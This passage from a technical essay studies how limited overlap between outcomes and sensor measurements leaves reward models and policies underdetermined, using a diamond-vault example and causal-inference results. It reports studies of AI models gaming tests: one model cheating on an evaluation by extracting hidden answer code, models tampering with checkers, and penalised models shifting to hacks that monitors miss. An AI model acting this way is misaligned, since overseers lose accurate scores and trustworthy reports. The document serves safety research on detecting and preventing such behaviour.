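Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary test would give little warning. Correlation doesn't account for all of the difference between the columns, which is 4.8 percentage points even at a correlation of 0, perhaps because conflicting pairs are closer calls. The difference grows to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. Across all of UltraFeedback the correlation is 0.63, so the third row is closest to the data as people would normally find them.

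Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the decline with a model in which the differences between two responses follow a normal distribution. A response that is better on both qualities wins whatever the weights are, so the weights can be learned only from pairs in which each response is better on one quality. The share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. It falls from 50% at ρ = 0 to 14% at ρ = 0.9. That would still be about 2,150 pairs out of 15,000, so the weights remain identifiable. The researchers therefore describe the result as a statistical problem caused by near-violations of positivity, not a failure of identifiability.

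Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment included a case with no overlap. It used HH-RLHF, a data set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. One part contains ordinary requests labelled for helpfulness, and another contains attempts to provoke harmful answers, labelled for harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how a labeller who cares about helpfulness would judge the harmful requests. With this version, they could control how many of the 30,000 training examples combined one aim with the other kind of prompt.

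They compared three reward models. The base model receives the labeller's aim as an extra input. The multihead model computes one set of features from the text and feeds it to a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the aim from those features, and training penalises features that make guessing easy. The table gives their accuracy on new examples in which the prompt didn't match the aim:

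| Mismatched examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched examples, every model stays below 55%, although the multihead and adversarial models reach about 68% on matched examples. The adversarial model is the least accurate of the three in this row but the most accurate in the other two. Raising the share of mismatched examples from zero to 10% improves its accuracy by 5.4 points and the base model's by only 1. A better design can gain more from a small share of mismatched examples, but no design in this experiment made up for having none.

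Both experiments concern qualities of texts and the aims of labellers. Neither required a model to distinguish an outcome from a sensor's reading of it, and neither involved tampering with a measurement. The accuracies are also modest even with plenty of overlap, perhaps because each reward model was a small network on top of fixed features from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model. The results support the general claim that limited overlap makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar combinations, but they don't establish what value of α would be enough in the vault.

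### Sampled and chosen divergences

Random examples rarely contain a mismatch, but a designer can create one by staging a theft with a doctored picture. With perfect labels, one staged theft separates u_O from u_M, whereas reaching a 5% error with random examples takes 230 of them at α = 1% and 23,000 at α = 0.01%. If each label is right 75% of the time, nine staged thefts and a majority vote bring the error just below 5%. That is about as many mismatches as the 1,040 random examples contain. Choosing the cases therefore reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 1/α, but it doesn't make each mismatch more informative.

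Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend the same approach for language models. They suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in only one quality, so that a rater's preference shows the effect of that quality alone.

A designer may be able to identify the correct utility from nine examples, but those nine would barely affect a policy trained on a million others. The maze results suggest that the policy has to encounter such cases often. A designer could repeat them or give them more weight, and regret-based training does something similar automatically.

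For an observer who wants to know what a trained system has learned, the equivalent of staging a theft is choosing the environment in which to watch the system. Amin and Singh work out how few environments this takes if the experimenter can arrange any transitions between a fixed set of d states. They assume that the system behaves optimally in each one and that the observer sees its whole policy. The method has three steps:

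1. Pair up the states and let the system either stay in its current state or move to the other one. Its choice reveals which state has the higher reward. Every pair can be part of the same environment, so each round halves the candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Adjust the probability until the system is indifferent. The probability at that point gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

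The gambles for all the states also fit into one environment, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty. The number of environments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error in each reward. With 1,024 states and an error of about 0.001, roughly 30 environments are enough, ten for each step. They determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant, unless the system has the same reward everywhere, because any behaviour is then optimal.

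A single choice can separate u_O from u_M. The observer offers the system either a stolen diamond with a doctored picture or a safe diamond with a broken camera. A system with u_M picks the doctored picture, and one with u_O picks the safe diamond. This works only if the system treats the choice as real and doesn't expect the guards to replace the system if it picks the picture.

Experimenters can rarely rearrange an environment at will, so Amin and Singh also consider a limited set of environments, such as mazes in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. Their algorithm tracks all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far. It then picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of them, however the system behaves. This greedy approach needs more environments than the best possible strategy to come close to the same guarantee, but only by a logarithmic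 factor.

In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and inference settings gave an inferred reward that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. Using several mazes can reduce this error, but only as far as the available mazes allow. If none of the available environments lets the system alter the picture or encounter a broken camera, the observer could try them all and still not know which goal the system has.

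## Seeing some kinds of divergence and not others

Training data often contain some of the ways a measurement can depart from its outcome but not others. Tests of recent language models suggest that such departures are common. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time (its *time horizon*). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

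METR estimates a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counts detected cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counts them as successes. It considers neither figure robust. The gap comes entirely from runs in which the score doesn't match actual success, so overlap exists in these tests, although METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects.

Similarly, a vault's training data may include some kinds of tampering but not others. The divergence set D then has a *covered* part, whose states appear in training with reliable labels, and an *uncovered* part, whose states never appear in training.

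### Hybrid goals

Suppose thieves can fool the camera by taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens or by feeding a false image into the video signal. Training includes thefts with a photograph, which the guard who opens the vault labels 0, but none with a false image in the signal. Let u_H be a **hybrid goal**, a utility that follows the outcome in every state that occurs in training and the measurement everywhere else.

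| State | Guard's label | u_O | u_M | u_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft with a photograph over the lens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theft with a false image | never occurs | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Enough labeled examples rule out the pure measurement goal, u_M, because thefts with a photograph have a probability above zero and u_M predicts the wrong label for them. But the hybrid goal, u_H, and the outcome goal, u_O, assign the same utility to every state that occurs in training. The two-hypothesis proof therefore applies to this pair, and no amount of data changes the odds between them.

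Filling all four cells of the original table would not help, because a theft with a photograph and a theft with a false image both fall in the cell where o = 0 and m = 1. The gap appears only when the description of the state also records how the picture came to be wrong.

With k uncovered kinds of tampering, a utility can follow either the outcome or the measurement in each, so 2^k utilities fit the data. One of them is u_O, and the other 2^k − 1 are hybrids. With ten uncovered kinds, there are 1,023 hybrids, and adding reliable labels for one of the ten still leaves 511.

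A network could quite easily learn a utility that treats photographs and false images differently, though such a utility may look contrived. Suppose the network first checks only whether the picture contains a diamond. When this check gives the wrong answer on thefts with a photograph, training could correct it by adding a second check, for the edges of the paper or the glare on its surface. The network would then give the right answer in every training state but still assign 1 to a theft with a false image, which has no paper edges. To rule out such a utility, the designer has to assume something about the utility's form.

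### How far the data determine a policy's value

The hybrid argument leaves a good deal known. Let a policy end in uncovered states with probability q, and suppose the designer knows how often it reaches each covered state. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each run ends after one step. The policy's value is

V = a + q · x,

where a is the contribution from covered states, meaning the probability of each one multiplied by its utility and added up, and x is the average utility in the uncovered states the policy reaches. The labels determine a. They place no limit on x beyond the range from 0 to 1, so

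a ≤ V ≤ a + q.

The interval has width q, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow it, because for every x some utility fits all the labels.

| Policy | Contribution from covered states | q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.95 |

Suppose policy B writes to the video signal in 60% of runs, and in those runs the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The data fit both u_H and u_O, but B's value is 0.95 under u_H and 0.35 under u_O.

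A designer using a worst-case rule compares the lower ends, 0.80 and 0.35, and picks A. This loses 0.15 if the true value of B is 0.95, while picking B could lose 0.45. A designer who maximises expected value should pick B only if they expect x to exceed 0.75, where 0.35 + 0.6x equals 0.80.

The worst-case rule excludes good options because it treats all novelty alike. A lock that the system has never used is also an uncovered state, so the rule assigns it the same utility as a theft. A system that followed the rule strictly would never try the lock, however good it was, unless a guard tested it first and so added it to the covered part of the data.

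Longer runs can make the interval much wider. Suppose a policy enters an uncovered state with probability 1% each night for a hundred nights, and the value is the average utility per night. If it always returns to covered states by the next night, the width is 0.01. If nobody knows what happens after the first entry, every later night is uncertain too, and the width rises to about 0.37.

### Bounds, narrower targets and plans within the data

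Researchers in causal inference have several responses to a structural gap. They can report bounds, study a narrower population, or compare only plans that the data support. Zivich and colleagues describe all three, and the data from their 246-person example show how the answers differ. Treating the sample proportions as exact, the probability of the response in each group is:

| Group | People | If treated | If untreated |
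|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, W = 1 | 67 | 41% | 36% |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 64 | 24% | 42% |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 100 | 20% | 44% |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 15 | 47% | unknown |

- **Bounds.** The missing probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Treating everyone instead of no one therefore lowers the probability of the response by between 10.3 and 16.4 percentage points. The width, 6.1 points, is the last group's share of the population.
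- **A narrower population.** Among the 231 people outside the last group, treatment lowers the probability by 14.0 points. The fifteen others get no answer.
- **A plan within the data.** Treating everyone, compared with treating only the last group, lowers the probability by 13.2 points across all 246 people. (The plan printed by Zivich and colleagues has the two actions the wrong way round, and would leave untreated exactly the group that cannot go untreated.)

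Koo and colleagues keep the original question and try to make the bounds narrower. They divide the average response under a policy into a contribution from inside a region with adequate data and another from outside it. For each point outside, they pick an *anchor*, usually the nearest point inside, and assume that the average response changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If the risk of disease is 20% at the anchor and L is 2 percentage points, the risk at an exposure three units away lies between 14% and 26%. In simulations where a standard method's intervals contained the true value less often than intended, theirs contained it at least as often as intended. In a reanalysis of pesticide exposure and hypertension in mothers, methods that assume positivity suggested protective associations. These associations were no longer supported when the response outside the region was allowed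 to vary even modestly.

The assumption of gradual change fits the pesticide case better than the tampering case. A false image can leave every sensor reading exactly as it would be on a quiet night, while the correct utility drops from 1 to 0. The distance between the two states, measured by the readings, is zero, so no finite L satisfies the assumption. Adding the diamond's true location to the description would separate the states, but the readings don't reveal that location.

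Narrowing the target is also risky when the policy determines which runs drop out. Among runs that stay in covered states, B has an average utility of 0.35/0.4 = 0.875, so it looks better than A, but this comparison leaves out the 60% of B's runs that matter most. Zivich and colleagues avoid this problem in their example because V and W describe people before treatment, so the treatment cannot move anyone out of the study.

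Narrowing can also remove needed data. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

An analyst of pesticides can study a rule that cuts exposure only when the resulting mixture occurs in the data and otherwise leaves exposure unchanged. Koo and colleagues object that this changes the question. The vault has a close equivalent, but there engineers can change the system to match the question, for instance by removing its access to the video signal. If that access was the only route to a false image, q falls to 0 for every policy, and u_H leads to the same behaviour as u_O.

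### Coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without letting it try anything new. Its theory has two versions of overlap, one more demanding than the other. The demanding version requires a limit on the concentrability coefficient of every policy under consideration. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) remark in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* that real data hardly ever meet this requirement, and that methods relying on it can be unstable when it fails. In the vault, it fails if any policy under consideration feeds in a false image.

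The weaker version requires coverage only of the best policy. Fu and colleagues achieve it with *pessimism*, the worst-case planning that Zhan and colleagues use, but applied to estimates of each policy's value instead of to reward functions. The gap to the best policy shrinks to zero as data accumulate, even if the data cover many other policies badly. Pessimism alone is not enough for this result, because another pessimistic method that Fu and colleagues analyse, which reweights the data, still needs coverage of every policy.

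Policies A and B illustrate when the weaker condition is enough. If the true value of B is 0.6, A is the best policy and the data cover it, so the worst-case rule loses nothing. If the true value of B is 0.95, B is the best policy but the data don't cover it, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the shortfall of 0.15 remains however many examples the designer collects. The designer can't tell from the data which case holds.

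Fu and colleagues allow for unrecorded factors that influence both actions and rewards, and handle them with an *instrumental variable*, which affects the results only through the actions. They still aim to maximise the recorded rewards. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, then in states where the picture is already wrong, pessimism about missing data protects only the picture.

### A penalty for leaving familiar states

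*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reward R̃ as a *correlated proxy* for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions of some base policy π₀. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising R̃ produces a policy with a lower true reward than π₀. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while cars behave like human drivers. Optimising average speed leads the controlled cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves quickly while cars stuck behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

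Their remedy penalises a policy for departing from the base policy's *occupancy*, μ, which is the share of time spent in each combination of state and action. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ_π² / μ_π₀ − 1,

with the sum over all combinations. Write J for the average reward of a policy and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under π₀. They prove that

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

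The left side is the gain in true reward. The right side is the gain in the proxy minus a penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from familiar states and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. The theorem requires that π take an action in a state only if π₀ sometimes takes that action there. Otherwise, a term in χ² would have a zero denominator.

The bound applies to the vault with R = o and R̃ = m. If, under the base policy, the diamond is safe and visible in 58% of runs, openly stolen in 40%, and stolen with a photograph hiding the theft in 2%, the correlation between o and m is about 0.96.

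| New policy | Camera shows a diamond | Diamond safe | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors more often | 72% | 70% | 0.06 | at least +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens in half of runs | 100% | 50% | 11.9 | at least −0.081 | −0.08 |
| Feed in a false image in half of runs | 100% | 50% | infinite | none | −0.08 |

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²). In the vault, the objective is about 0.69 for locking the doors more often, 0.60 for the base policy and 0.52 for taping up photographs, even though photographs produce a perfect picture. The penalty works here without any reliable labels because photographs are rare under the base policy. The objective completely rules out false images, which never occur under the base policy, and it would rule out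 the untried lock for the same reason.

The usual practice in training language models is to penalise changes in the probability of each action instead. Small changes in action can add up over a long run, however. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that chose nearly the same doses as the base policy but led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The median true rewards, in thousands, were:

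| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Staying close to a base policy can also mean forgoing much of the achievable reward. In a simulated pandemic, the base policy had a true reward of −12.26. The best result with any of the penalties was −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not identify.

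In practice, a second network estimates χ² by learning to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. This network could not detect a false image from the picture alone, so its input would have to include the act of writing to the video signal.

### Does penalising known hacks prevent unseen ones?

Neither the hybrid argument nor the intervals predict what a trained network will do in uncovered states. A network that learns not to tape up photographs might also avoid false images, depending on how it generalises. Several experiments with language models test this by penalising some kinds of reward hacking and measuring others.

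In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a list of numbers and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It also has access to the code that checks the answer, so it can earn the reward by tampering with the check or changing the problem. The true reward, whether the expression solves the original problem, is easy to compute but hidden from the model. The model had earlier been trained for this task on another model's answers, about 1.2% of which involved cheating.

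Khalifa and colleagues then penalised all tampering during reinforcement learning and tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two standard collections of programming problems. Cheating takes a different form on these problems, such as writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into the program. The table shows how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests cheated, as a share of all that passed.

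| Benchmark | No penalty | Largest reduction with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

The penalty therefore reduced a form of cheating it had never targeted. But the 15% on HumanEval is still five times the 3% the model showed before any of this training. The network's behaviour in new situations lay between what we would expect under u_O and under a hybrid.

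Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, obtained a much worse result in a version of the same environment. Their model, Qwen3-8B, could cheat in three ways, and a monitor detected only one of them. A penalty eliminated that kind of cheating, so the monitor no longer detected any, but another kind rose from 1.6% of responses before reinforcement learning to about 26%.

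A toy experiment in the same paper isolates the mechanism. A small model answers simple questions, and on questions about colour it earns a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty on detected words, the model learns to use "indeed", for example by saying that a banana is indeed yellow.

These results are compatible because the penalties had different gaps in the two experiments. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack that the training environment allowed, so the model had to generalise to forms of cheating that had been neither rewarded nor penalised. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, the undetected hacks occurred during training and earned the full reward. The labels were therefore reliable in one part of D and followed the measurement in another, as they would if a guard checked for photographs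 and a camera watcher labelled everything else. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail this way, and they do not estimate how often this happens in practice.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was overt enough to detect. If later models showed much less cheating, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

Transfer also depends on how similar the hacks are. *Sycophancy* is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and *length bias* lets a model gain reward by writing more. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a detector trained on either of these recognised the other fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors transferred less well between either of these and gaming programming tests, scoring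 only 0.55 to 0.62. Mitigation trained on sycophancy still lowered the rate of such gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

Hacking also spread across these categories. Training a model to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy.

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without a penalty. Their method adds two groups of neurons to the network. When the monitor flags a response, training updates only the group meant to absorb bad behaviour, and the researchers delete that group after training. Since flagged responses keep their reward, switching to a hack that the monitor misses earns no extra reward. In the arithmetic task, this reduced all three kinds of hack to nearly zero. When cheating was impossible, the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Undetected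 hacks can still survive the deletion if what the group learned from detected ones doesn't generalise to them.

Another approach moves hacks from the uncovered part of D to the covered part as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds suspicious patterns during training and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing tasks, it allowed longer training and led to better responses. Retraining the reward model on the same discoveries did not prevent reward hacking, and the model's accuracy on its own test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The penalties are added only after a hack appears in training, so they miss any hack that first appears after deployment.

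Developers can also search for hacks before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes an agent that searched for exploits in the environments used to train the models on software repairs. It found many that had not come up in training. The developers repeatedly closed the exploits and reran the agent until it found none that worked in any environment. A more capable model might still discover exploits that the agent could not find, either during training or later.

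## Assumptions that can stand in for missing overlap

When training cannot cover part of the divergence set, a designer can instead assume something about the form of the utility. The assumption shrinks the hypothesis class, and if only one remaining goal fits the data, that goal is identifiable. The designer's conclusions about the uncovered states are then only as reliable as the assumption.

Zivich and colleagues describe the restrictions in a statistical model as outside information added to the data. Using them requires the further assumption that they are correct. In their example of 246 people, nobody with V = 0 and W = 0 went untreated, so that group's probability of the response without treatment is missing. An analyst could assume that this probability differs between W = 1 and W = 0 by the same amount for both values of V. Among untreated people with V = 1, it rises from 36% at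 W = 1 to 42% at W = 0. Adding the same rise to the 44% among untreated people with V = 0 and W = 1 gives 50% for the missing probability. Under this assumption, treating everyone instead of no one lowers the probability of the response by 13.4 percentage points, whereas the data alone allow any reduction from 10.3 to 16.4 points.

The analyst can test the same assumption on treated people, where all four groups have data. It predicts 2.5% for the last group, but the actual figure is 47%. This is a good reason not to rely on the assumption for untreated people, although it doesn't prove the assumption false for them.

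### Two sensors in the vault

Suppose the vault has a camera with reading m₁ and a scale under the diamond with reading m₂. Training contains three kinds of state, and a guard who opens the vault labels them:

| State | o | m₁ | m₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, both sensors right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft with a false picture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

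There are eight combinations of o, m₁ and m₂, and the labels determine the utility of three of them. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, then 2⁵ = 32 utility functions fit the data.

Now suppose the designer assumes that the utility is additive:

u = a · o + b₁ · m₁ + b₂ · m₂.

The label for a theft with a false picture gives b₁ = 0. The label for a safe diamond gives a + b₁ + b₂ = 1, so a + b₂ = 1.

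If the designer also assumes that the two sensors have the same weight, then b₂ = b₁ = 0 and a = 1, which leaves only u_O. The camera's failures then determine the utility when the scale fails and when both sensors fail, although neither case occurs in the data.

If the weights are free, u_O still fits, but so does the utility with a = 0 and b₂ = 1. This hybrid goal depends on the scale and not the camera, so it assigns 1 to any theft in which the scale still shows the diamond's weight. Further thefts with false pictures don't rule it out, because each one only shows again that b₁ = 0.

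The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption of equal weights, and it isn't obvious what would justify that assumption. A network receives a picture from the camera and a number from the scale, and nothing in ordinary training makes it treat the two alike. The data can't show that the assumption is wrong, because both utilities fit every label. A label on a theft with a false scale reading would test the assumption, but the assumption would no longer be needed once we had that label.

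### When effects are identifiable without the usual conditions

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, work out exactly how much an analyst has to assume. They express the assumptions as two classes. One contains the permitted rules for who receives treatment, and the other contains the permitted joint distributions of covariates and potential responses. A candidate explanation takes one member from each class. They prove that the average effect is identifiable if and only if, for any two candidates that could arise in a valid study, at least one of these is true:

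- Both give the same average response.
- They give different distributions of the covariates.
- They give different distributions of covariates and responses among the people who received the treatment.

If the averages are the same, it doesn't matter which candidate is right. Either of the other two differences would show up in the data. The "only if" matters most here, because it means that no method can identify the effect if the classes contain two candidates that match in everything observable but have different averages. No estimator can separate u_O from u_M for the same reason.

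One application is the *regression discontinuity design*, in which a cutoff decides who is treated. Suppose a hospital operates on every patient with a severity score x above 0.5 and on nobody else, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below the cutoff, the risk of death without surgery is 0.2 + 0.4x. If the same line continues above the cutoff, the average risk without surgery over all patients is 0.4. But the data would fit equally well if the risk rose more steeply above the cutoff, in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and the average would then be 0.5.

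According to Cai and colleagues, earlier results for this design needed strong linearity assumptions to identify the average effect. They show that assuming the expected response is a polynomial is enough. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, and the assumption excludes the curve with the bend because it is not a polynomial.

Extrapolating this way can be very unstable. If the estimated curve is off by at most 0.001 below the cutoff, then at x = 1 a straight line can be off by 0.003, a cubic by about 0.1, and a polynomial of degree five by more than 3, which is useless for a probability. Cai and colleagues therefore need a stronger condition to estimate from a finite sample. Their bound on the number of patients grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, and also with the richness of the two classes.

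Assuming that the utility is a polynomial doesn't solve the problem in the vault example. Suppose o is the share of the diamond's weight still in the vault and m is the share the scale shows, both between 0 and 1. If m = o throughout training, the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The utilities u = o and u = m are both linear polynomials, and they agree only on the diagonal. The result of Cai and colleagues requires overlap on a region of positive volume, which in two dimensions means positive area, and a line has zero area. If the scale had small random errors, the data would fill a band around the diagonal. Reliable labels in that band would determine a polynomial over the whole square, including the corner where the diamond is gone and the scale shows its full weight. But data from the band can't be used to check whether the utility is a polynomial that far away.

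Cai and colleagues also cover the opposite case, where overlap holds but an unrecorded factor influences who gets treated. Suppose everyone's chance of treatment lies between 10% and 90%, whatever the value of that factor. Two distributions of the response can then fit the same data only if neither density ever reaches nine times the other. Two normal curves with different averages always break this limit far enough from the centre, so assuming a normal response identifies the effect, though the evidence comes from the tails, where data are scarcest.

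### Surgery and anaesthesia

Surgery and its anaesthetic are a close medical counterpart to the diamond and its picture, because the two exposures always occur together. An earlier US study found that children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy had a 31% higher risk of a behavioural disorder. Either the surgery or the anaesthetic could be the cause. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, try to separate their effects using insurance records of more than 16 million births. No mother in these records had either exposure without the other, so restricting the study to groups with overlap would leave nobody.

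Their solution relies on *mediators*, variables through which a cause has its effect. They use events after the operation, such as infection, bleeding, a hospital stay of more than seven days, premature birth and low birth weight. Along with the usual conditions on confounding, the method needs three things to be true:

- Surgery affects the child's diagnosis only through the mediators.
- Anaesthesia does not affect the mediators.
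- Every combination of mediator values has a probability above zero among mothers who had the operation.

Leaving out covariates, the risk with anaesthesia but no surgery is then

Σ Pr(diagnosis | M = m, operation) · Pr(M = m | no operation),

with the sum over all values m of the mediators. The first factor includes the effect of the anaesthetic, because all of these mothers received it. The second replaces their complications with those of mothers who had no surgery. With invented numbers, and premature birth as the only mediator:

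| | Premature births | Diagnosis if premature | Diagnosis if not | Diagnosis overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 30% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| No operation | 10% | 15% | 5% | 6% |

The risk with anaesthesia alone is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. The two groups differ by 7 percentage points, of which 5 come from the anaesthetic and 2 from the surgery. If anaesthesia also caused premature births, the formula would wrongly count that part of the harm as an effect of surgery.

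The method still requires positivity, but for the mediators, much as latent positivity requires it for features of a text. This is also why Pitts and colleagues cannot estimate the effect of surgery without anaesthesia. They would need diagnosis rates for mothers who had surgical complications but no operation, and no such mothers exist. The inflamed appendix or gallbladder also always accompanies the operation, so they have to assume it has no direct effect on the child's diagnosis. They call their assumptions strong and do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

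### What could be the mediator in the vault?

The mediator has to come between the diamond and the label, not between the diamond and its picture. If the vault's lights sometimes fail, for example, the picture goes dark while the diamond is safe, so the data already contain a mismatch between the two.

The guard's search is a candidate. Suppose the guard records whether they find the diamond before assigning a label. They miss it in 5% of the runs in which it is safe and never find it when it is gone. In training, the picture always shows correctly whether the diamond is there. To predict the label for a theft in which the picture still shows the diamond, the designer looks at the runs in which the picture shows the diamond but the guard doesn't find it. If the guard labels these runs 0, the labels follow the search, and the predicted label for the theft is 0. If the guard labels them 1,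 the labels follow the picture, and the predicted label is 1. Either way, the designer learns what the labels track without staging a theft.

The prediction assumes that the diamond affects the label only through the search and that the picture does not affect the search. The second assumption fails if the guard checks the monitor first and then searches less carefully. The prediction must also be learned from runs in which the guard overlooks the diamond, so it can't be made if that never happens.

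This calculation shows how the guard assigns labels. To find out which goal a network has learned, the designer would need a mediator inside the network, such as an activation that the picture does not affect and that carries all the network's information about the diamond to its decision. Such a mediator is hard to find because the network learns about the diamond from sensor readings, and the picture is one of them.

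### Benchmarks with several measurements

Another assumption is that a network which predicts several measurements will represent the outcome behind them in a usable way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing methods that rely on this assumption. Each has a *trusted* part, in which every measurement matches the outcome, and an *untrusted* part, in which some measurements are false and the designer doesn't know which. The trusted part therefore has an overlap rate of zero. The untrusted part includes cases from D, but its only labels are the measurements.

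| Data set | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples | Fake positives in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there after a short program has run | Three properties of the vault's contents | Programs made of simple actions | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Simply written stories | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of an edited version of the text | Separate conditions, and no misleading edits | 2% |
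| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten tests | Programs of at most four lines | 4.5% |

An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome is also positive and a *fake positive* if it is not. The task is to score real positives higher than fake ones. Roger and colleagues measure success by the probability that a random real positive outscores a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

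They first train a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Most of their detectors are probes on this model's activations. In the table, the "combined measurement" is positive when all the individual measurements are.

| Detector | Training | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning (baseline) | Train a fresh model on trusted examples only | The outcome is easier to compute than the combined measurement |
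| Measurement prediction (baseline) | Use the model's own prediction of the combined measurement | The model is more confident about real positives |
| Trusted probe | Fit a probe to the trusted examples | The probe picks up the outcome instead of the combined measurement |
| Tampering-evidence probe | Separate untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones | Complete tampering resembles partial tampering inside the network |
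| Dirtiness probe | Separate trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fake positives look stranger than real ones |
| Concept erasure | Remove the combined measurement from the activations, then fit a probe to trusted examples | The remaining information that predicts trusted labels concerns the outcome |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Stop training the combined prediction on untrusted positives | The network won't connect signs of tampering to that prediction |

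On the diamond data, the tampering-evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All three clearly beat the baselines. According to the paper's summary, they nearly match a probe trained on the true outcomes, but according to its section on the diamond results, none comes close.

A good score doesn't show that a detector works for the intended reason. Exclusion fine-tuning has two parts that are meant to work together, but Roger and colleagues found that one part alone scored 0.90. They conclude that their explanation of the method probably doesn't account for its success.

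The results were weaker elsewhere. On the generated stories, the tampering-evidence probe did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the tampering-evidence probe beat the baselines but did much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes.

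On function correctness, no detector did better than the simplest baselines. One reason is that the model predicted individual measurements poorly, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.97 on the diamond data. Another is that conflicting measurements mean little here, because an honest mistake can easily make a program fail one test and pass the others. The model may also never compute whether the program is correct, since it can predict a test result by checking only the lines of code that the test uses. Roger and colleagues don't know whether the failure reflects a realistic weakness in the detectors or a flaw in the data set.

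### What disagreement between sensors reveals

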